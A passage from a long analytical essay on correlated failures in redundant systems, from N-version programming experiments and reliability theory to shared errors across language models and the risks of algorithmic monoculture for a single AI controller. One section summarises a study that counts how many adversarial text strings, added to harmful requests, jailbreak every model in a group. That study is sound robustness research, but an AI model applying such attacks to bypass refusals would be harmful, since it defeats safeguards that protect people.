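Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a vote among three failed 131 times. They present this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

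More than half of that original average came from one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so added 218 to the mean across the 48 programs. Voting handles such a program very well, because the other two members of its group outvote it. Without that program, the other 47 average 173 failures each, and the improvement from voting is much smaller.

Voting did little against the circle mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the averages are consistent with all of them containing the mistake. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three include at least two programs with the mistake, and those groups fail on all 419 inputs. Averaging their failures over all the groups gives the reported 131. A single program picked at random would have had a 38 percent chance of containing the mistake, and the mistake would have had a 31 percent chance of deciding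 the vote in a random group of three.

With five programs the figure would have been about 27 percent, and a much larger group would almost certainly have outvoted the mistake, because only a minority of the programs made it. Voting would have made matters worse if more than half had made it, and nobody knows in advance whether a mistake will be that common.

The table below compares four experiments that give failure rates for both single programs and groups of three. It omits Kelly's experiment, which used only 100 inputs, possibly chosen for their difficulty. Voting in that experiment reduced failures only from 27 to 20 percent of inputs, according to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply.

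| Who wrote the programs | Number of programs | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, vote among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Virginia and California | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| Graduate students at four universities (NASA) | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Undergraduates in Hong Kong | 34 | 1,390 | about 3 |
| AI coding agents | 48 | 387 | 131 |

The Hong Kong figure in the last column is the corrected count. Among these four groups, the agents' programs were the most reliable individually and gained the least from voting, a factor of three compared with at least seventeen for the human programs in the table. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on one mistake in one specification. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, and acknowledge that another run would probably give different counts. The table also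 doesn't show that AI agents now program better than people in general, since, as The Shape of Code points out, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A second experiment from 2026, reported by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more problems. They asked twelve AI models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, sometimes telling the model to reason step by step and sometimes to find an unconventional solution. They discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, and compared the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

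On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, about 72 percent did. Backups were less independent on the unusual inputs, where one would most want them.

To measure what this cost, Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent programs would have achieved:

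effectiveness = (reliability with voting − reliability of one program) / (reliability if independent − reliability of one program).

Reliability here is the chance of passing every test for a problem. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting achieved all the improvement that independent failures would give, and 0 means that it achieved none. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95. Effectiveness was 0.44 with five programs, almost the same as the 0.43 with three.

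Mixing models made the most difference. Effectiveness was 0.44 for groups that mixed models but 0.24 when all five programs came from one model. It was 0.37 when all five used one programming language, and 0.42 when they used one style of instruction. Asking one model to be original was therefore a poor substitute for using different models. If a single AI controller wrote all its own components, the same-model figure would be the closest guide to how well they could back one another up, although contest problems are very different from running a power grid.

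Mixing models did not always improve reliability either. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. No combination beat the best single model. The twelve models did not include the largest systems of the time, and the test left out problems that the models found very easy or very hard, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models or other work. The advantage of mixing models over using several programs from one model seems more robust, because all twelve models did better in a mixed group of three than in a group made up only of their own programs.

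Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, programs had to use the positions of values on a grid to work out which were connected. The 34 faulty solutions they examined had 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying flaw. These programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged, and small differences in the code determined which tests they failed. Tests that happened to separate these programs would have made them look much more independent than they were.

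The experiment's baseline for independence treats all the tests in each category as equally hard. But if some inputs are harder for every programmer, human or machine, programs written with no contact will still fail together on those inputs.

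## Why do separate designs share failures, and what does diversity still buy?

Before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, Eckhardt and Lee had already modeled mathematically the idea that some inputs are harder for every programmer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they proved that unless every input is equally hard, separately written programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

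### The difficulty function

Their model treats each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that anyone might write to a given specification, some of which are more likely to be drawn than others. The difficulty function θ(x) (theta of x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If three in ten programs drawn this way would fail on an input, θ for that input is 0.3.

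Suppose two teams each draw a program. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Isolating the teams could not possibly achieve more independence than this. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall failure rate is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average,

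P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Multiplying the two failure rates gives E[θ]² and leaves out Var(θ). The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur.

Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time, slightly more than the 25 percent expected if the results were independent. The difference arises because both coins depend on the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

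When one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the other program also fails on it rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) give the example of a computer-controlled airliner. Landing in severe wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, is harder to program correctly than level flight in perfect conditions, whichever team does the programming.

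Littlewood and colleagues give a simplified example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A team has a 10 percent chance of writing a program that fails on inputs 2 and 4, a 60 percent chance of writing one of two programs that fail on inputs 3 and 4, and a 30 percent chance of writing one that fails only on input 5. For each input, θ is the sum of the chances of writing a program that fails on it.

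| Input | Share of all demands | θ | Share × θ (one program fails) | Share × θ² (both fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on only 0.0058² = 0.0000336 of demands, about 110 times less often than they actually do. The second program still helps, because it gets the right answer 36 percent of the time when the first one fails.

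Much milder variation in difficulty also reduces the benefit of diversity. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable for real projects, no input causes more than one program in ten to fail, and about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 demands. A majority vote among five programs fails about a hundred times less often, but if the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee invented these figures because nobody had measured θ.

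The theorem resolves part of the dispute with UCLA. Isolating the teams more strictly can't remove the variance, because the model already assumes perfect isolation. But the result is an average over all pairs of programs that teams might write, and a particular pair can do much better, like the two Hong Kong programs that never failed together. The formula is also of little use for predicting a new system's reliability, since estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs.

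### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee treated the teams as interchangeable, so that an input has the same difficulty for all of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose that one team must use method A and the other method B, where a method can be a programming language, an algorithm or a way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

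P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose a system receives two equally common kinds of input. On the first kind, 1 percent of programs written by method A fail, as do 3 percent of those written by method B. On the second kind, the percentages are swapped. Both methods have an average failure rate of 2 percent, so if two programs failed independently, they would fail together on 4 in 10,000 demands. Two programs written by method A fail together on an average of 5 in 10,000, while one written by each method fail together on an average of 3.

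Mixing methods usually helps even if the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, θ_A θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The programs in a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than those in AA and BB pairs do on average. Littlewood and Miller proved a similar result for larger systems in which one working program is enough. If the methods are equally good and there are fewer methods than programs, the best system spreads the programs as evenly as possible over all the methods. For example, with five programs and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC.

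The condition that the methods be equally good matters because an AB pair can be less reliable than an AA pair if method B produces much worse programs, even when B is very different from A. Two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can also make a better pair than the two best methods. A manager would need to know the difficulty functions to tell which case applied, and in practice nobody does.

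Negative correlation between failures does occur. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a study of early programs from the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection system. Some pairs of faults never made both programs fail at once, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Other pairs coincided far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived.

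### Why a vote can do worse

These results apply where one working program is enough, as in a reactor protection system. Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity can do harm in systems that use majority voting.

In a hypothetical system, three kinds of rare input each occur once in 1,000 demands. Program A fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third, so each program fails twice in 1,000 demands. But two programs fail on each kind, so a majority vote among the three fails three times in 1,000, while three copies of A would fail only twice. If the system needed only one program to be right, it would never fail, because one of them is right on every input.

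Voting also makes failure more likely on any input where more than half of the population fails. In the five-input example, Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a failure rate of 0.0063 for a vote among three separately written programs, slightly higher than the 0.0058 for a single program. As more programs vote, the rate approaches 0.0085, the combined share of inputs 3 and 4.

### What separate teams still share

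Separate teams usually work from the same specification. Bishop reports that in an experiment at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, the specification accounted for only 12 of 104 faults, but for 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. In the Project on Diverse Software, the experimenters found seven faults when they compared the finished programs, and all seven came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one program each, because the teams had interpreted the specification differently.

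A clear but wrong specification therefore leaves none of the diversity that an ambiguous one can allow. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that an incorrect instruction to all the teams would make every program fail on the inputs it affects. In the model, θ is 1 for those inputs. The system's failure rate can't fall below the share of all demands that those inputs make up, however many programs the system has and however it combines their answers.

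Bishop warned that relying too heavily on software diversity could lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggested that diversity might make more sense at a higher level, for example in a second protection system that works on a different principle. Nuclear plants can stop a reaction with shutdown rods or with boron in the water, and a mistake in the requirements for one need not appear in the requirements for the other. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that using different sensors and physical principles does not guarantee that design faults will cause failures independently.

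Shared tests also make programs more likely to fail together. Popov and Littlewood showed that if two teams debug their programs with separately chosen sets of tests, the programs still fail independently on any given input. If both teams use the same set, the chance that both programs fail on that input goes up by a variance term, which measures how much the chance of a fault surviving differs between possible test sets. The increase occurs because a set that misses a fault in one program is likely to miss it in the other.

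If tests take a lot of work to devise but little to run, two teams can do better by running both sets of tests on both programs than by testing separately, because the improvement in each program outweighs the loss of diversity. But an incorrect test can leave the same fault in several programs. In the Project on Diverse Software, an incorrect acceptance test caused a fault shared by some programs that the experimenters had considered perfect.

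Programmers also take similar courses and consult the same reference works, so teams that have never met can share a misconception or copy the same misprinted formula. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, cite an argument that programmers are taught too uniformly for separately written programs to count as diverse. They call diversity the primary defence against common-cause failures in a nuclear plant's digital controls, but say it makes the system more complex and may not protect against some causes.

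Some of the dependence comes from the task itself. Suppose a program must answer yes if any of several conditions holds. If it gets one condition wrong, the final answer is wrong only when all the other conditions are false, because any true condition would make the answer yes anyway. The other conditions are false on the same inputs for every program, so unrelated mistakes in two programs affect the final answer on the same inputs. If the other conditions are all false on one input in a hundred, Bishop's analysis gives about a hundred times as many joint failures as there would be if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's missile problem had many steps of this kind, and Bishop suggested that it might be something of a worst case.

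### One better program or several

A project with enough money for three programs could instead spend it all on one. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several diverse programs running in parallel were significantly better than even the best single program, especially where failure has serious consequences.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, disputed this. Hatton had accepted that the programs' failures are dependent, but his argument depended on voting's advantage growing as the programs improve. Knight and Leveson's data broadly support that. Across all 27 programs, a single program failed 19 times as often as a vote among three. The ratio fell to 7 without the four worst programs, but rose to 59 without the ten worst.

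The NASA data on navigation software have the opposite trend. Voting cut failures by a factor of only two to five in the four operating conditions where single programs failed on fewer than five inputs in 10,000. It cut failures by factors of 12 and 64 in the two conditions where single programs failed more often. Van der Meulen's finding that failures become more correlated as programs improve also counts against Hatton. Hatton's conclusion may be right for some projects, but nobody knows how to tell in advance which ones.

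*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, cites the computer scientist Lui Sha, who argued that when development time is limited, one reliable program is almost always better than three. Littlewood and colleagues think the answer depends on how freely a project can move effort from one program to another. The case for a second program is stronger when engineers have already done everything useful to improve the first.

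A second program also protects against the chance that the first is unusually bad, which nobody knows beforehand. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second program halves the average failure rate, but cuts the rate that engineers could promise with 99 percent confidence by a factor of ten. This would happen if good programs all shared a few faults, while the extra faults in bad programs affected different inputs from one program to the next.

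Bishop compared three diverse programs with a single program by considering the chance that each program has no faults. If that chance is p, the probability that at least two of the three are fault-free is p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5, three programs are no better than one. At p = 0.9, using three reduces the risk more than threefold, and at p = 0.99 about thirtyfold. Diversity therefore helps most when the programs are already very good, which makes it a poor substitute for careful work. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that any two faulty programs will fail together. But it is optimistic in assuming that each of the three is as likely to be fault-free as a single program that received all the effort, and that their chances are independent, which a mistake in the shared specification would rule out.

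### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 airliners. The computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other and each running different software. If their outputs differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts itself down and another pair takes over with a different mix of software. Airbus wanted extra confidence in airliners that depended on software more than any earlier civil aircraft. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the aircraft's safety certification did not rely on this diversity.

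Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the programs separate would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. If most of the faults that survive testing come from the requirements, as they did at Karlsruhe, talking to the people responsible for the requirements may prevent more failures than writing another program would.

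Both companies used different processors side by side. Littlewood and Strigini consider this essential in airliners because manufacturers have to buy complex, notoriously faulty microprocessors off the shelf and have little or no control over their design.

Experience in service has not settled whether Airbus gained much from design diversity. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001, no one had reported a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in any safety-critical system with diverse software, but a good single program might have had the same record. Diverse programs had sometimes disagreed in service, but temporary hardware faults could explain some of these disagreements, and the software faults that manufacturers reported were not dangerous.

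### Copies and different designs inside one controller

A single controller of the world could back up its parts with copies or with different designs. A copy that receives the same input as the original gives no protection against a design fault. In the five-input example, two copies of one program fail together as often as one program fails alone, at an average rate of 0.0058, while two separately written programs fail together at a rate of 0.0037. Writing the programs separately therefore gives partial protection, and using different methods could improve it.

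Identical copies of a program can help if their inputs or internal states differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The computers survived 82 percent of software failures, because many of these depended on a momentary state of one machine that did not occur on the other. In an experiment with Knight and Leveson's programs, researchers slightly altered inputs that had caused a failure and ran the program again. It failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the fault. A controller with a mistaken idea of what people need would probably fail again at a rate near the top of that range, since small changes in its inputs would not correct the idea.

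Different designs would help more, but the gain would depend on who made them and how. If the controller wrote all its components by one method, an input that was hard for one would be hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee described. It might do better by using very different methods, or by keeping some systems designed by people or other machines. It would also need a way to settle disagreements between systems. A reactor can shut down on a single alarm, but a government cannot stop supplying food or power whenever two of its systems disagree. The controller might have to rely on majority votes, where the benefit of diversity is less certain.

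## Do today's AI models make the same mistakes?

A controller could look for components with different weaknesses among AI systems from different companies. A plural world would also need its systems to differ, so that one could keep working when another failed. Today's large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are the best available evidence on how much such systems would differ.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

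*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choices. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

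When two of Meta's models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Meta had built one of them from a close relative of the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer even more often, 99.87 percent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

They then used a regression to estimate how agreement varies with each characteristic of a pair when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they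 still make are more often the same ones. Van der Meulen found something similar in programs written by people.

### What an extra model is worth

Suppose N equally good models each make a judgment, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the judgments is then worth as much as averaging

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, even a million models are worth less than two independent ones.

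*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines AI judges, which are models that decide which of two answers to a prompt is better. Six leading models were right 89 percent of the time on one standard test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the six were worth about 1.9 independent judges. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. At that correlation, the calculated limit is about 1.7, however many models are added.

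A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one of the models voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

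Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions. That is far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, and the gap remained when the group had only one model from each provider's family. Sixteen shared failures is a small number, and mistakes in an answer key can make every model look wrong together. Still, someone who tested backups only in pairs could badly overestimate how much protection a large group gives.

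*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, was only 0.12. This is a counterexample to the idea that the best models must fail alike, though it comes from one pair of models on a small set of tasks.

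### Errors in forecasting

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Newer models have since replaced all three. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this. Spiro concluded that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise added.

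The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same outcome enters both errors. Imagine two forecasters who ignore the questions and pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and suppose half the outcomes are yes. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each forecaster's numbers have a variance of 1/12, so their errors correlate at

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore show a correlation close to Spiro's figure. Spiro contrasts that figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research. A fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions.

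On average, all three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. This is a better sign of a shared bias.

### Weaknesses that one attack can exploit

An adversarial input is one altered to make a model fail. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different adversarial inputs an attacker needs to defeat every model in a group. If one input defeats them all, the group is no safer against that attack than a single model.

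The researchers started with three groups of 20 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks in the first group differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Those in the second also differed in how the researchers trained them, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third group, which was the most diverse, took the most separate attacks to defeat.

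The researchers then tested distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They trained the diverse group on digits labelled by a single "teacher" network. Afterwards an attacker needed substantially fewer inputs to defeat 85 percent of the group. The individual networks were about as hard to defeat as before, so testing each one alone would not have revealed the change.

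For language models, the attacks were strings of text added to harmful requests that the models should refuse. The table gives the average number of different strings needed to defeat every model in a group.

| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
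| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Extra training can also weaken each model's defences separately, which would lower these numbers even if the models shared no new weakness. But in a third group, of ten small models, individual resistance fell by about 5 percent while the group measure fell by 15 percent, so individual weakening probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A firmer test would train each model on the outputs of a different teacher and see whether the group measure fell as far.

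### Does counting companies measure diversity?

Little evidence supports judging the diversity of a group of models by counting the companies that made them, though this is the easiest method. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading judge models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for Gemini judges, all from Google. The data also did not show that the small models that made numerical estimates were more alike within a family than across families.

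Pairing a leading judge with a weaker one whose weights anyone can download lowered the correlation to 0.07. But mixed groups did not always give the most accurate votes. Littlewood and Miller's warning about pairing different methods of unequal quality applies here too.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to infer similarity from the text that models produce. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used file compression to compare them. If two texts have patterns in common, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs for each separately. With C(x) as the compressed size of text x, and xy as the two texts joined end to end, the distance between them is

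(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Two texts can also look similar because they use the same characters equally often. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled texts.

They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer, beyond what chance would produce. Pairs whose writing had less structure in common failed together less often. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between structural difference and excess joint failure was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The most different pairs still had about half as much excess joint failure as the most similar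 pairs. After allowing for accuracy, differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing about joint failure, so models that express different ideas may still fail on the same questions.

A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in rank that the other factors leave unexplained. Tieman and Markou criticise counting providers as a measure of diversity, but they tested their own measure against accuracy and meaning, not against a provider count. Their measure is plausibly better, and it would be easy to compare the two directly.

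### What might make models alike

Companies train language models on much of the same public text, so a mistake or gap that is common on the internet can reach all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this mathematically for models trained on one dataset. Training another model on the same data may avoid errors that come from the randomness of training, but it does not help with errors that come from the data.

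Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. A random dataset of n people includes nobody from that group with probability 0.999^n, which is 37 percent when n is 1,000. If the group is missing, every model trained on that dataset may misjudge the same people, however many models there are. The dataset needs about 7,000 people to bring the chance of missing the group below one in 1,000.

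Models can also come to share mistakes through distillation, since a student model can acquire its teacher's weaknesses along with its abilities. Similar design and training methods may also contribute. Nearly all language models use the same basic transformer architecture, and companies refine them with ratings from people, who may reward the same habits everywhere. Spiro lists shared data, refinement from human ratings and architecture as possible causes but does not separate their effects.

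The digit experiments isolate causes best, because the researchers built the groups themselves and could vary training, architecture and the shared teacher. The experiments with language models isolate the effect of distillation less well because they include no comparison with separate teachers. Kim and colleagues' regression shows only that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tend to make similar errors, and models from one company usually share data, staff and methods all at once. None of these studies trained large language models on separate data to see whether their errors diverged, which would directly test the most common explanation.

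The apparent shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checked this and flagged 5.5 percent of its questions as suspect. Removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

### How much agreement is too much?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that nobody can call agreement excessive without first deciding how much to expect. Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study that found 60 percent agreement on Helm.

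Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model has a 90 percent chance of getting any easy question right and a 30 percent chance on any hard one, so its overall accuracy is 60 percent. On any one question, the two models' chances of being right are independent.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy questions | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
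| 50 hard questions | 4.5 | 24.5 | 29 |
| All 100 questions | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Expected from 60 percent accuracy alone | 36 | 16 | 52 |

The models agree on 70 questions, instead of the 52 expected from overall accuracy alone. The only cause is that some questions are hard for both, though someone who knew only the overall accuracy might conclude that the models had copied each other. The 9 extra joint failures come from the variance of the difficulty function.

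Kim and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a model that errs picks the most tempting of three wrong options three-quarters of the time, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, two independent models will agree on 59 percent of their shared errors (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), which is almost exactly the average on Helm.

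Jo and colleagues reanalysed both collections with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the answers to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty, then predicts how often models should agree if nothing else connects them. They treated every answer option as an item, so a tempting wrong option counted as hard to reject. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement, and for some pairs of models it turned a strong positive correlation slightly negative.

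This does not show that the models are diverse, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If the models all share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation shrank to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. The method is therefore least able to detect a monoculture when every model in the sample belongs to it. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

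They leave the question open for Helm. For Hugging Face, they conclude that there is some monoculture, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than specialisation by subject.

The format of a test can also create misleading patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and that pattern depended on one small model. Letter preferences can't explain the shared errors in numerical estimates, because those questions have no answer options.

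When one model is used to catch another's mistakes, the joint failure rate matters whatever the baseline, because a mistake goes uncaught even if both models fail only because the question is hard. The baseline matters more for choosing a remedy. If a question would be hard for any system, building a different one will not help much, but if it is hard only for models trained in the current way, a different kind of training might help.

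### One algorithm for every decision

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence, warns that widespread reliance on a few models, mostly American and Chinese, creates single points of failure. Applications in healthcare, finance and education use these models, and a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. The experts add that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

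In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are less worried about algorithmic monoculture, which they define as using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. They mostly discuss hiring, where the usual objection is that an applicant the algorithm rates poorly will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen applicants independently.

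Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs matter more than interviews. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however many algorithms the firms use. This reply does not apply to a system that controls everything, because it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A wrong decision about one region's food supply does not guarantee a right decision somewhere else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture probably would exclude more people where nothing limits how often the same person can be chosen, as when every film festival can give its prize to the same actor.

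They give more weight to the objection that many algorithms can draw on more information than one. They answer in part that real algorithms make correlated errors, so using many of them gains less than the theory predicts. The studies of language models support this answer, which applies to a plural world as much as to a job market. They also argue that competition limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. This limit does not apply to a singleton, because it has no rivals.

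A single controller could pool the judgments of many models. In hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, one algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates chose better people than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But the simulated firms made independent errors, and averaging does not remove an error that all the models share.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling concerns learning. An algorithm that always picks whatever looks best may abandon a good option after a run of bad luck. If several groups learn separately, they are less likely to all be unlucky. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the best option. A single algorithm could avoid the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, but they doubt that this is practical in a market, where customers want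 the best-looking option now and no planner chooses the algorithm. Their doubt applies less to a controller, which could act as that planner.

However, these models measure success by average results or by what everyone eventually learns, and a firm that makes a bad hire can hire again. Suppose that each of 100 regions has a 1 percent chance of suffering a ruinous mistake. On average one region suffers it, whether the regions fail independently or all together. But the chance of losing all 100 is 1 percent if they fail together and practically zero if they fail independently. That difference is enormous for a civilization that could recover from losing one region but not from losing them all. Deliberate experiments would not help with a mistake that ruined every region either, because nobody would be able to use the lesson.

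## What limited the damage when one design was used everywhere?

No design flaw has yet ruined every region of the world at once, and people recovered from the best-documented failures of very widely used designs. In 2024 a single file crashed millions of computers, but nearly all were working again within ten days. In 1970 a new strain of fungus spread through the American corn crop, where most plants shared one weakness, but yields set a record the next year.

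### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. New versions go through long testing. Between versions, the company sends out small files of detection rules so that Falcon can recognize new kinds of attack.

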